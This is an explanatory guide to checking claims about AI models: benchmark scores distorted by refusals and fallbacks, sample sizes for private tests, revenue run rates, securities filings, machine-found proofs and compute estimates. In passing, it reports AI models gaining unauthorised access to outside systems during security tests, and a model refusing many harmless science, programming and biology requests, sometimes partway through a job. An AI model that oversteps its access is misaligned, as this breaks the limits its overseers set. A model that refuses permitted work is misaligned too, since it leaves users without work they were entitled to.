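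The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus's work for Fable's.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 refused requests at a high rate. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. *The Batch* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th.

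The 93.18% measures how well the service works for a customer who has switched on the fallback, while the 55.56% measures how often Fable itself gives a right answer. Neither measures what the underlying model could do without safeguards, but together they allow an estimate. If both come from the same runs, the difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Opus got right after Fable had refused. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, since it got 55.6% right. That means it was right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it did answer. The model's accuracy on all the questions without safeguards could still be outside that range, because the classifiers blocked biology and chemistry questions far more often than physics ones. Anthropic's own result, which Mowshowitz lists in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was 94%.

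A composite index can hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's tasks touched the forbidden subjects.

Other testers made other choices:

- Artificial Analysis published one blended score, the 64.9 mentioned earlier, and disclosed that Opus had stepped in on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam the share was 9% and the score 53%, so Fable's own right answers made up between 44% and 53% of the test.
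- The makers of Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of those it handled alone and 17.6% of those that involved Opus, for a total of 22.0%. They also reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit, since a 35% share would give a total of 21.0%. The figures may count different things, and an analyst should ask before quoting them together.
- ARC Prize refused to run its private test at all.

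ARC Prize objected to Anthropic's data retention, not to refusals. Anthropic required every user of Fable to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize's testing policy requires companies to keep no data, because its puzzles lose their value if they end up in training. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 next to the model's release date, so a reader who sees only the table could think the scores were available at release.

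The product also changed after its release. Anthropic suspended it within days because of a US export control directive and restored it on 1 July, as *The Batch* recounts in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The restored version had a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless programming requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that this version scored 54.8% on the company's software test, APEX-SWE, about 10 points lower than in June, while its results on professional tasks barely changed. Anthropic also revised the system card to record that a safeguard against certain kinds of AI development now triggered a switch to an Opus model. An undated score for "Claude Fable 5" could therefore refer to at least two products that behave differently.

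By September, Vals AI had started to publish both scores when a model used a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 22.90% on SRE Bench with help from older models and 10.69% when tasks with help count as failures. The fallback was involved in 195 of the 262 tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 it handled alone, or 42%, which neither published score shows. Readers deciding whether to buy the model need the 22.90%, while those judging how good it is at such work need the 42%, along with a warning that those 67 tasks may be easier than the rest.

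### A procedure for private tests

Developers optimise their models for public tests, so a private test can help show how far an improvement extends. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive puzzle test, when GPT-5.6 Sol had under 8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though not necessarily on the test itself.

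A useful private test needs no special equipment:

1. Take tasks from real work that has never been online. Write down what counts as a correct answer before running anything. Don't choose tasks because one of the models has failed them, since that biases the test against it.
2. Fix the settings and record them: the exact model name, the provider, the effort level, the instructions, the tools and the limits on time and length.
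3. Decide in advance how to count refusals, fallbacks, timeouts and answers in the wrong format. Report each of them separately.
4. Run all the models on the same tasks on the same day.
5. Remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before grading. If a language model does the grading, use one from a company whose models aren't in the test, and check some of its decisions by hand.
6. Save every prompt, answer and log entry with the date.
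7. Run each task several times, and run the whole test again every few weeks.

Blind grading matters most when quality is subjective. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, language models grade the work. The judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the bias towards models from a judge's own family. AutomationBench-AA doesn't need a judge, because a program can check whether the right email or record exists at the end. An analyst working alone can save many hours by using tasks that a program can check.

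An analyst who saves the models' answers can correct a grading mistake without paying for new runs. In September, Artificial Analysis found that the grader for one of its coding tests had been failing correct programs that took more than 60 seconds to run. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results.

Tests should count format errors separately from wrong answers, as a blog post from the week of Fable 5's release shows. In *Claude Fable 5*, 3h4x (2026) gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ten tasks, three times each. Fable passed all 30 runs and Opus passed 22. Four of Opus's eight failures were right answers in the wrong format. Those four should count as failures for someone whose software needs an exact format, but not for someone who reads the answers personally, which halves the gap between the models.

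Three of the eight failures came from a single riddle, so the 30 runs are not independent. Fable did better on six tasks and tied on four. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win all six of the untied tasks about 3% of the time. That is fair evidence for Fable, but the author wrote the tasks to make models fail, and the gap might be much smaller on ordinary work.

### How many tasks are enough

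Most private tests are too small for the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose that one model solves 14 of 20 tasks and another solves 17, or 70% and 85%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.85 × 0.15/20) = 0.13

or 13 points, so the 15-point gap is only 1.15 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by three tasks or more about a third of the time.

The number of tasks needed for a reliable test depends on the gap the analyst wants to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

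n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. For 70% and 85%, this comes to about 120 tasks per model. With 20 tasks, the analyst would detect the same true difference only about one time in five. Smaller gaps quickly become unaffordable. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 tasks.

Giving both models the same tasks lowers the number of tasks needed to tell them apart. If the better model is the only one to succeed on 20% of the tasks, and the worse model is the only one to succeed on 5%, about 85 tasks are enough. Running 20 tasks six times each provides less information than running 120 different tasks.

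A test with 20 tasks can still reveal that a model refuses a whole category of requests, ignores a formatting rule or costs five times as much as expected. If one model solves 6 of the 20 tasks and another solves 17, the gap is more than four standard errors, which is large enough to report. If they solve 14 and 17, the analyst can report only that the test found no clear difference.

### Catching silent changes

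Companies sometimes change a model after its release without changing its name, and a one-off test can't reveal this. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cheap enough to run every day. It gives 16 models a little over 100 short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photo, decoding a cipher or finding a route on a transit map. A full run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. To save money, the team runs the most expensive models less often. A program marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the expected text.

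In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between the 26th and the 27th. On the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change may have caused the fall, but a slight fall on one day is weak evidence of that. If a model gets a fifth of the tasks right half the time and always answers the others the same way, the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference under 6 points could easily be chance. The same noise explains why Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72% in August, kept swapping ranks.

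Watching many models also produces many false alarms. Checking 16 models every day for a year means 5,840 comparisons, and at the 5% level nearly 300 of them would look significant even if no model had changed. A sensible rule is to ignore any change smaller than three standard errors and to repeat the test the same day when a larger one appears. If a drop persists, the analyst should read the saved answers, because a change in how the model writes its answers may have lowered the score. Anthropic's models, for example, often lost marks on GardenBench for adding an explanation to an otherwise correct answer.

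In March and June 2023, for example, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. In the first version of their study, its accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, but every number on the list was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would show the same drop. When the researchers added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The model had changed, but the first test made its loss of ability look much larger than it was.

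### Users' first impressions

Thousands of people will have posted opinions of a new model long before an analyst can finish 120 tasks, and these opinions help the analyst find what to test. Users of Llama 4 noticed within days that the model they had downloaded wrote differently from the one on Arena, which gave long answers full of emojis. They were right, and they could not have learned the reason from a benchmark score. Complaints about tone, laziness or misunderstood requests can also reveal faults that standard tests miss. GPT-6.2 Astra could rank second on the Intelligence Index and still disappoint most of the users Mowshowitz heard from, because users often give less precise instructions than tests do.

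First impressions are poor evidence of how common a fault is. If 10% of users dislike a model and they are five times as likely as other users to post about it, about 36% of the posts will be negative. Many early users also reuse prompts they refined for the previous model, and the company's servers may be overloaded in the first days. The people who post most are often programmers, whose experience may not carry over to other work. Thousands of people may also share a complaint that comes from a single screenshot.

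An analyst can get more out of such reports by asking for the prompt, the settings and the full answer, then running the prompt several times on both the new model and the old one. A failure that appears in eight runs out of ten on the new model and never on the old one is worth publishing, whatever the prevailing opinion on X. Specialists sometimes do this work themselves. After Fable 5.1 came out, LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* examined when the model refused biology questions, as well as whether it did. On most of the company's tests, the majority of refusals came after the model had started the analysis, typically four commands in. Users were losing half-finished jobs, and LatchBio advised them to switch on a fallback model.

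## Checking claims about revenue, research results and computing power

An analyst has to use documents and other figures to check claims about how much a model's maker earns, whether a result the model produced is new, or how much computing went into its training, because running the model doesn't reveal these things. The usual problem is that a figure is true but measures something other than what readers assume.

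### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

AI companies often report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. This is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, but the period can also be a quarter or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate.

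Anthropic's method is better known, though only through an unnamed source, in a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026). The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. A company with $3 billion of usage in 28 days and $500 million a month from subscriptions would have a run rate of $45 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's calculation as a similar mixture. Most subscriptions continue from month to month, but a customer who finishes a big job can stop buying usage the next day, and the formula still counts the sales from that job 13 times.

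On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put the September figure at almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure followed Anthropic's way of counting because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

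Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the product.

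The next day, the same number appeared as a forecast. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. An analyst who finds "$70 billion" in an old article has to work out whether it is a September figure that includes partners' shares or a December forecast. By the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, which Forlini's article puts at roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. That implies OpenAI expected around $62 billion by then, which is plausible if it expected to reach $70 billion in December.

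### Testing a run rate against a quarter

In November OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue (July to September) was $10 billion. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the number to one person familiar with an investor call on 10 November. The Wall Street Journal saw documents on the results. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the details, including second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

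Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average annual rate of $40 billion, but if revenue is growing, the rate at the end of the quarter is higher. If OpenAI's revenue had grown by the same percentage every month, September would have brought in $3.8 billion, for a run rate of $45 billion. The reported figure of almost $50 billion is possible, but only if growth sped up towards the end of the quarter.

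A run rate of $70 billion would have required $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together, less than two average months of the second quarter. Revenue would have had to fall in the summer and then more than double in September, so the quarterly result fits the lower figure. It can't show whether the $70 billion was correct by Anthropic's method, because the $10 billion uses OpenAI's method.

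An analyst can also check the size of the adjustment. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the sales they bring in. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a gap of $20 billion would require partner sales of $125 billion a year, more than the whole $70 billion. So OpenAI must be leaving out a far larger part of those sales. The Reuters report says that OpenAI excludes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, whereas Axios says that it records its share of some partner sales. These accounts don't quite match, and only OpenAI's own accounting notes could resolve the difference.

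An analyst can still compare the companies by converting either one's figure to the other's basis. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Partners bring in about half of its sales, so deducting their 16% share of those sales lowers the total by 8%, to about $15.6 billion. In the other direction, raising OpenAI's $10 billion by 40%, the increase from 50 to 70, gives $14 billion. Anthropic was ahead either way, by about $6 billion under the first conversion and $3 billion under the second.

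Reported losses need the same care. The Journal's documents gave OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter as $10.9 billion and its adjusted margin as −109%, which are consistent. Landymore's article has an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter, not described as adjusted. Companies usually leave some costs out of an adjusted figure, most often the shares they give to staff, so both losses could be right.

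### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company has gone public. Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a Form S-1. The form contains financial statements, accounting methods, major contracts and a long list of risks. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the disclosed revenue as $4.585 billion for 2025, $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second.

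An outsider can use these numbers to check earlier leaks. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May. Four times the second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion, and May is the middle month of that quarter, so the leak was accurate. Reuters' sources said the run rate passed $65 billion in July. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $67.8 billion, only slightly more. Most of that quarter's 47% growth must therefore have happened before or during July, and sales can have grown only modestly over the rest of the summer, a slowdown that the 47% figure alone does not show.

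A filing also makes it harder to choose a flattering definition of profit, because all the definitions appear in one document. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports four results for the first half of 2026:

| Measure | Result | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | Includes a $72.4 billion charge because notes that convert into shares had risen in value |
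| Operating result | −$693 million | Counts the costs of running the business, including pay in shares |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion | Leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9 billion | Counts money when it arrives or leaves |

The first number made a good headline but is little use for judging the business, since no cash left the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic profitable, which is true of the last two rows but not of the second. The gap between the operating and adjusted results grew from $2.3 billion in the whole first half to $3.1 billion in the third quarter alone, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. Staff shares are a real cost to the other shareholders, so an analyst should give both results.

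Some of the most useful facts in a filing never appear in a company's announcements. Anthropic disclosed that its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It had also signed seven large contracts for computing capacity. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts their total at $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Before using either total, an analyst should check the contracts to see which ones it includes.

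Press accounts of a filing can also contain factual errors. Tully gives Anthropic's cash and short-term investments as $122 billion, while Rijo gives $131.7 billion and shows the two amounts that add up to it. An analyst who has the filing can check which figure is right in a minute.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 94 pages, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned investors about. Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it to happen. Statements about what has already happened are more informative, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

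The SEC does not vouch for the contents either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. The first version had no full results for the third quarter. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding them, but Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard, and he expected them in the next amendment. Meanwhile, he used leaked figures from Bloomberg of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted margin. The amendment of 2 November reported $16.96 billion and 15%, so the leaked revenue was too low by 1% and the leaked margin by more than a quarter.

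Amendments are easy to overlook because most reporters write about the first version. An analyst should compare each one with the version before it. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November, for instance, included a statement on how far AI was speeding up its own research.

### Ten Erdős problems

Someone who announces that an AI model has solved an open problem is claiming that the solution is correct, that nobody had found it before, and that the model did the work. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

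In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks their status. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Bloom's site marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

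The solutions were correct, and GPT-5 had done something useful by finding them, since a proof can go unnoticed for decades in a paper whose title doesn't hint at it. The mathematicians who ran the searches had written more carefully that the problems were "listed as open". Weil's version changed a claim about how a website listed the problems into a claim about whether they had been solved. The error was easy to catch, because Bloom's site explained what "open" meant, and anyone who asked to see one of the ten proofs would have been referred to somebody else's paper.

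Bloom corrected the record within hours because he knew the list better than anyone. An analyst without that knowledge can check fastest by asking the person who maintains the list or someone who has worked on the problem. Finding the result in an older paper disproves a claim that it is new, but a search that finds nothing only makes the claim more likely.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed the proof, and the much shorter version that followed, with his own computer checks.

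Proofs of famous conjectures used to take years to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and a panel of twelve referees spent about four years on it before reporting that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the proof in a form that a computer could check completely.

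Alpöge and Claude delivered that form at the start. Lean's kernel, the short program that checks each step, could go through all 17 million lines without anyone reading them. People had to check a few other things:

1. The theorem at the end says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of it, so nobody had to rely on a version that Anthropic had written for the purpose.
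2. The proof uses only the standard axioms. An author can add an axiom that assumes the result, or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean has a command that lists everything a theorem depends on.
3. The files compile on other people's computers, preferably with a second, independently written kernel as well.

An honest error is most likely to be in the wording of the theorem. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124. The proof was valid, but mathematicians noticed that it proved an easier version than the one Erdős and his co-authors had posed in an earlier paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, many experts knew enough to spot such a difference, because the statement is short and they had known it throughout their careers.

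The proof was also clearly new. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize, so an earlier proof could not have gone unnoticed in an obscure journal. The remaining claim is about who did the work. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which Lean can't confirm. To check it, an outsider would need the full record of the conversations, including the failed attempts, and would still have to judge how much an expert's good hints contributed.

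### What outsiders can settle quickly

Outsiders can settle a claim quickly when finding the answer is hard but checking it is cheap, and when the company publishes the whole answer. These are rough times for the common kinds:

| Claim | What an outsider needs | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or a factored number | A computer | Minutes |
| A proof in Lean | The files and someone who can read the statement | Hours to days |
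| A faster program | The code and comparable hardware | Hours to days |
| A proof in ordinary mathematical prose | Specialists willing to read it | Weeks to years |
| The problem was open | Experts and a search of the literature | Days, and never with certainty |
| A new material or drug | A laboratory, samples and raw data | Months to years |
| The model did it with little help | Complete records of the work | Impossible unless the company shares them |

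Laboratory results are slow to check because the evidence isn't in the announcement. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, an AI-guided robot laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues went through the published X-ray measurements and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They argued that in many cases the lab had made a known material and the software had misidentified it. The leader of the A-Lab project defended the work. This dispute was also about novelty, but it couldn't be settled with a kernel, and two groups of specialists read the same measurements differently.

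On 20 November, a careful analyst would have written that Anthropic had released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that others were running it. A day later, the analyst could leave out that others were running it.

### Two ways to count computing

Claims about computing power matter partly because laws refer to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Companies seldom publish the total, so outsiders use one of two formulas. The first starts from the model:

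operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token it reads, a model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller items, such as the extra work for very long texts, and doesn't cover later training in which the model writes its own practice answers.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

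operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is commonly between 30% and 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Mistakes about peak speed are surprisingly common. Nvidia's specification for its H100 chip lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that speed requires sparsity, a shortcut that training runs seldom use. Without sparsity the speed is 989 trillion, so using the larger number doubles the estimate.

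### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the inputs for both formulas in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

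6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well over the threshold.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Of these, 2.664 million went into the main training on the 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing the number of operations by that time gives 343 trillion per second for each chip. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit one. DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, so the lower percentage is the stricter one. Both percentages are believable, whereas 90% would have been a reason to suspect one of the inputs. The duration fits too, since DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need 54 days to run 2.664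 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported that the training took less than two months. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which makes the total $5.576 million. A month later, when its reasoning model R1 became famous, people around the world cited that number as the cost of building a leading AI model. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and many commentators blamed the cheap Chinese model.

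The technical report had explicitly defined the $5.6 million as the rental value of the chips for the final training of V3. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also omits salaries, the cost of running the model for users, the later training that turned V3 into R1, and the purchase price of the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $61 million, excluding buildings and cabling. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all.

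People wrongly compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with American companies' whole budgets. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for only a minority of this. The rest went into experiments, unreleased models and other work. A fair comparison would compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the cost of the final run of a similar American model, at the same price per chip-hour. DeepSeek would still have looked more efficient, but by a much smaller factor.

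### Estimating what companies don't disclose

For most leading models in 2026, neither the number of parameters nor the number of chips is public. Epoch AI then estimates how much computing power went into training from whatever evidence is available, such as an executive's remark about the size of a cluster, the date a data center opened, or a price. Without such evidence, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This is the weakest method, because better training techniques raise scores without using more compute.

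Epoch labels its computing estimates by how far off they may be. For a "confident" estimate, the 90% range extends about a factor of 3 in either direction, for a "likely" one about a factor of 10, and for a "speculative" one about a factor of 30. A likely estimate of 10²⁶ operations therefore has a 90% range of about 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. If a rival model's estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ with the same label, nobody can say with confidence which model took more computing. People often leave out these ranges when they copy the numbers into a chart.

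Extending a trend can't replace evidence about the particular model. For years, each new flagship had used more computing power than the last, but Epoch concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than it used for GPT-4.5.

Data centers are easier to study, because a company can't hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch keeps a public map of the largest sites and estimates their power mainly from three kinds of evidence:

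- Satellite images show when the foundations, roofs and cooling equipment appear. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans on the cooling units indicate how much power the site can use. Designs and fan speeds vary, and an estimate from images alone can be wrong by as much as a factor of two.
- Permits and utility filings list equipment. If an air-quality permit covers 100 backup generators of 2.5 megawatts each, the site probably uses no more than 250 megawatts, and less if some of the generators are spares.
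- Company statements give a planned capacity. They are often about a final size that the site won't reach for years, so the images have to show how much of it exists.

No single kind of evidence is enough. When xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, it applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. Thermal images showed at least 33 of them giving off heat. An analyst who relied on the application alone would have missed more than half of the turbines.

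Analysts can check their estimates for individual sites against total chip sales. Epoch estimates these sales from chipmakers' financial reports and what analysts know about prices. If a company earned $60 billion from AI chips in a quarter at an average price of $40,000, it sold 1.5 million of them. At $30,000 it sold 2 million, so the estimate depends as much on the uncertain price as on the audited revenue. Sales figures include chips at small and secret sites that aren't on any map, but they don't show who ended up with the chips or whether the buyer has switched them on.

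Estimating the computation in a training run from the building that houses it takes several more steps, each with its own error. Suppose a site has 300 megawatts, 80% of this reaches the computers, and each chip with its share of the equipment needs 2 kilowatts. The site then holds 120,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and all of them work on one model for 90 days at 35% utilization, the run takes about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 250 times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

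Suppose the power could be off by a factor of 1.5, the share of the chips used for this run by 2, the duration by 1.5 and the utilization by 1.3. If all the errors went in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of nearly 6. Independent errors partly cancel out, and combining their logarithms in the same way as standard errors gives a factor of about 2.6, or a range from 3 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷. Most of this uncertainty comes from the share of the chips, which satellite images don't show.

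Securities filings can also narrow the range by suggesting an upper limit. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 850,000 chips running continuously for three months at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, or nearly 1.3 million at $2. If all of them were H100s training one model at 35% utilization, they would perform between 2 and 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic spent much of the money on answering customers' prompts, so its largest training run that quarter probably used far fewer operations.

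## Judging work that companies have not released

Outsiders can measure a company's spending and data centers fairly well, but they have much less evidence for judging a model it hasn't released. They usually start from the company's released models, which are already out of date when they come out.

### Why public models lag

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent those seven months testing the model, teaching it to refuse dangerous requests and preparing to serve it to customers. Companies also hold models back because they cost too much to run for millions of people, seem too dangerous to sell, or were only a step towards another model.

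Staff often use a model before its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. An unreleased model can therefore help build its successor while the public still judges the company by an older model.

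The same release delay puts outsiders further behind when progress is faster. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's internal capability index at 29 points a year. At that rate, outsiders who get a model three months after staff began using it are about 7 points behind. At the pace before October 2025, which was roughly half as fast, they would have been about 4 points behind.

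### Signs of unreleased work

**Release gaps** are the weakest sign of how unreleased work is going. A long gap can mean that a model failed, is unusually large, or is taking longer to test. A short gap doesn't show that everything went well, as OpenAI's autumn releases proved.

Staff statements have been right about the direction of progress but hard to convert into numbers. In November 2025 the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that heavy users at Anthropic thought it had doubled their productivity, by the median estimate, or more than tripled it, by the mean. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, readers suspected that these figures were inflated. One pointed to a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

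The self-reports have kept rising. Anthropic's staff reported a mean gain of 4 times with Mythos Preview, and about 12 times with the best internal model in October 2026. The 12-times figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. None of these numbers measures how fast the models improve. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output, unless more code can replace the other work.

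Ignoring the staff would also have been a mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that people inside the companies had been warning loudly about faster progress, and that METR's finding in November should have surprised nobody who had listened. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

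Job advertisements show what a company is preparing for. When Altman advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, he mentioned models that were beginning to find critical security flaws and systems that can improve themselves. OpenAI's risk ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra later confirmed that he was right about both. An analyst could have learned the subjects from the advertisement, but not the dates or the ratings.

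Leaks are good evidence that a project exists but poor evidence of its significance. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q*. The project was real and led to the reasoning model o1 ten months later, but the reports set off weeks of speculation, which nobody could check, about a dangerous breakthrough. In 2026 a leak described a new tier of Anthropic models, larger and more capable than Opus, and Mythos later fit that description.

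Filings are the most reliable of these signs, though lawyers choose the wording and the company chooses much of the timing. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's first S-1 as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop", and noted its claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. Anthropic also confirmed in the filing that it would host embedded evaluators but would not slow down on its own. It did not tell investors how close it thought it was to a threshold in its own safety policy until it amended the filing a week later.

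### The model OpenAI shelved

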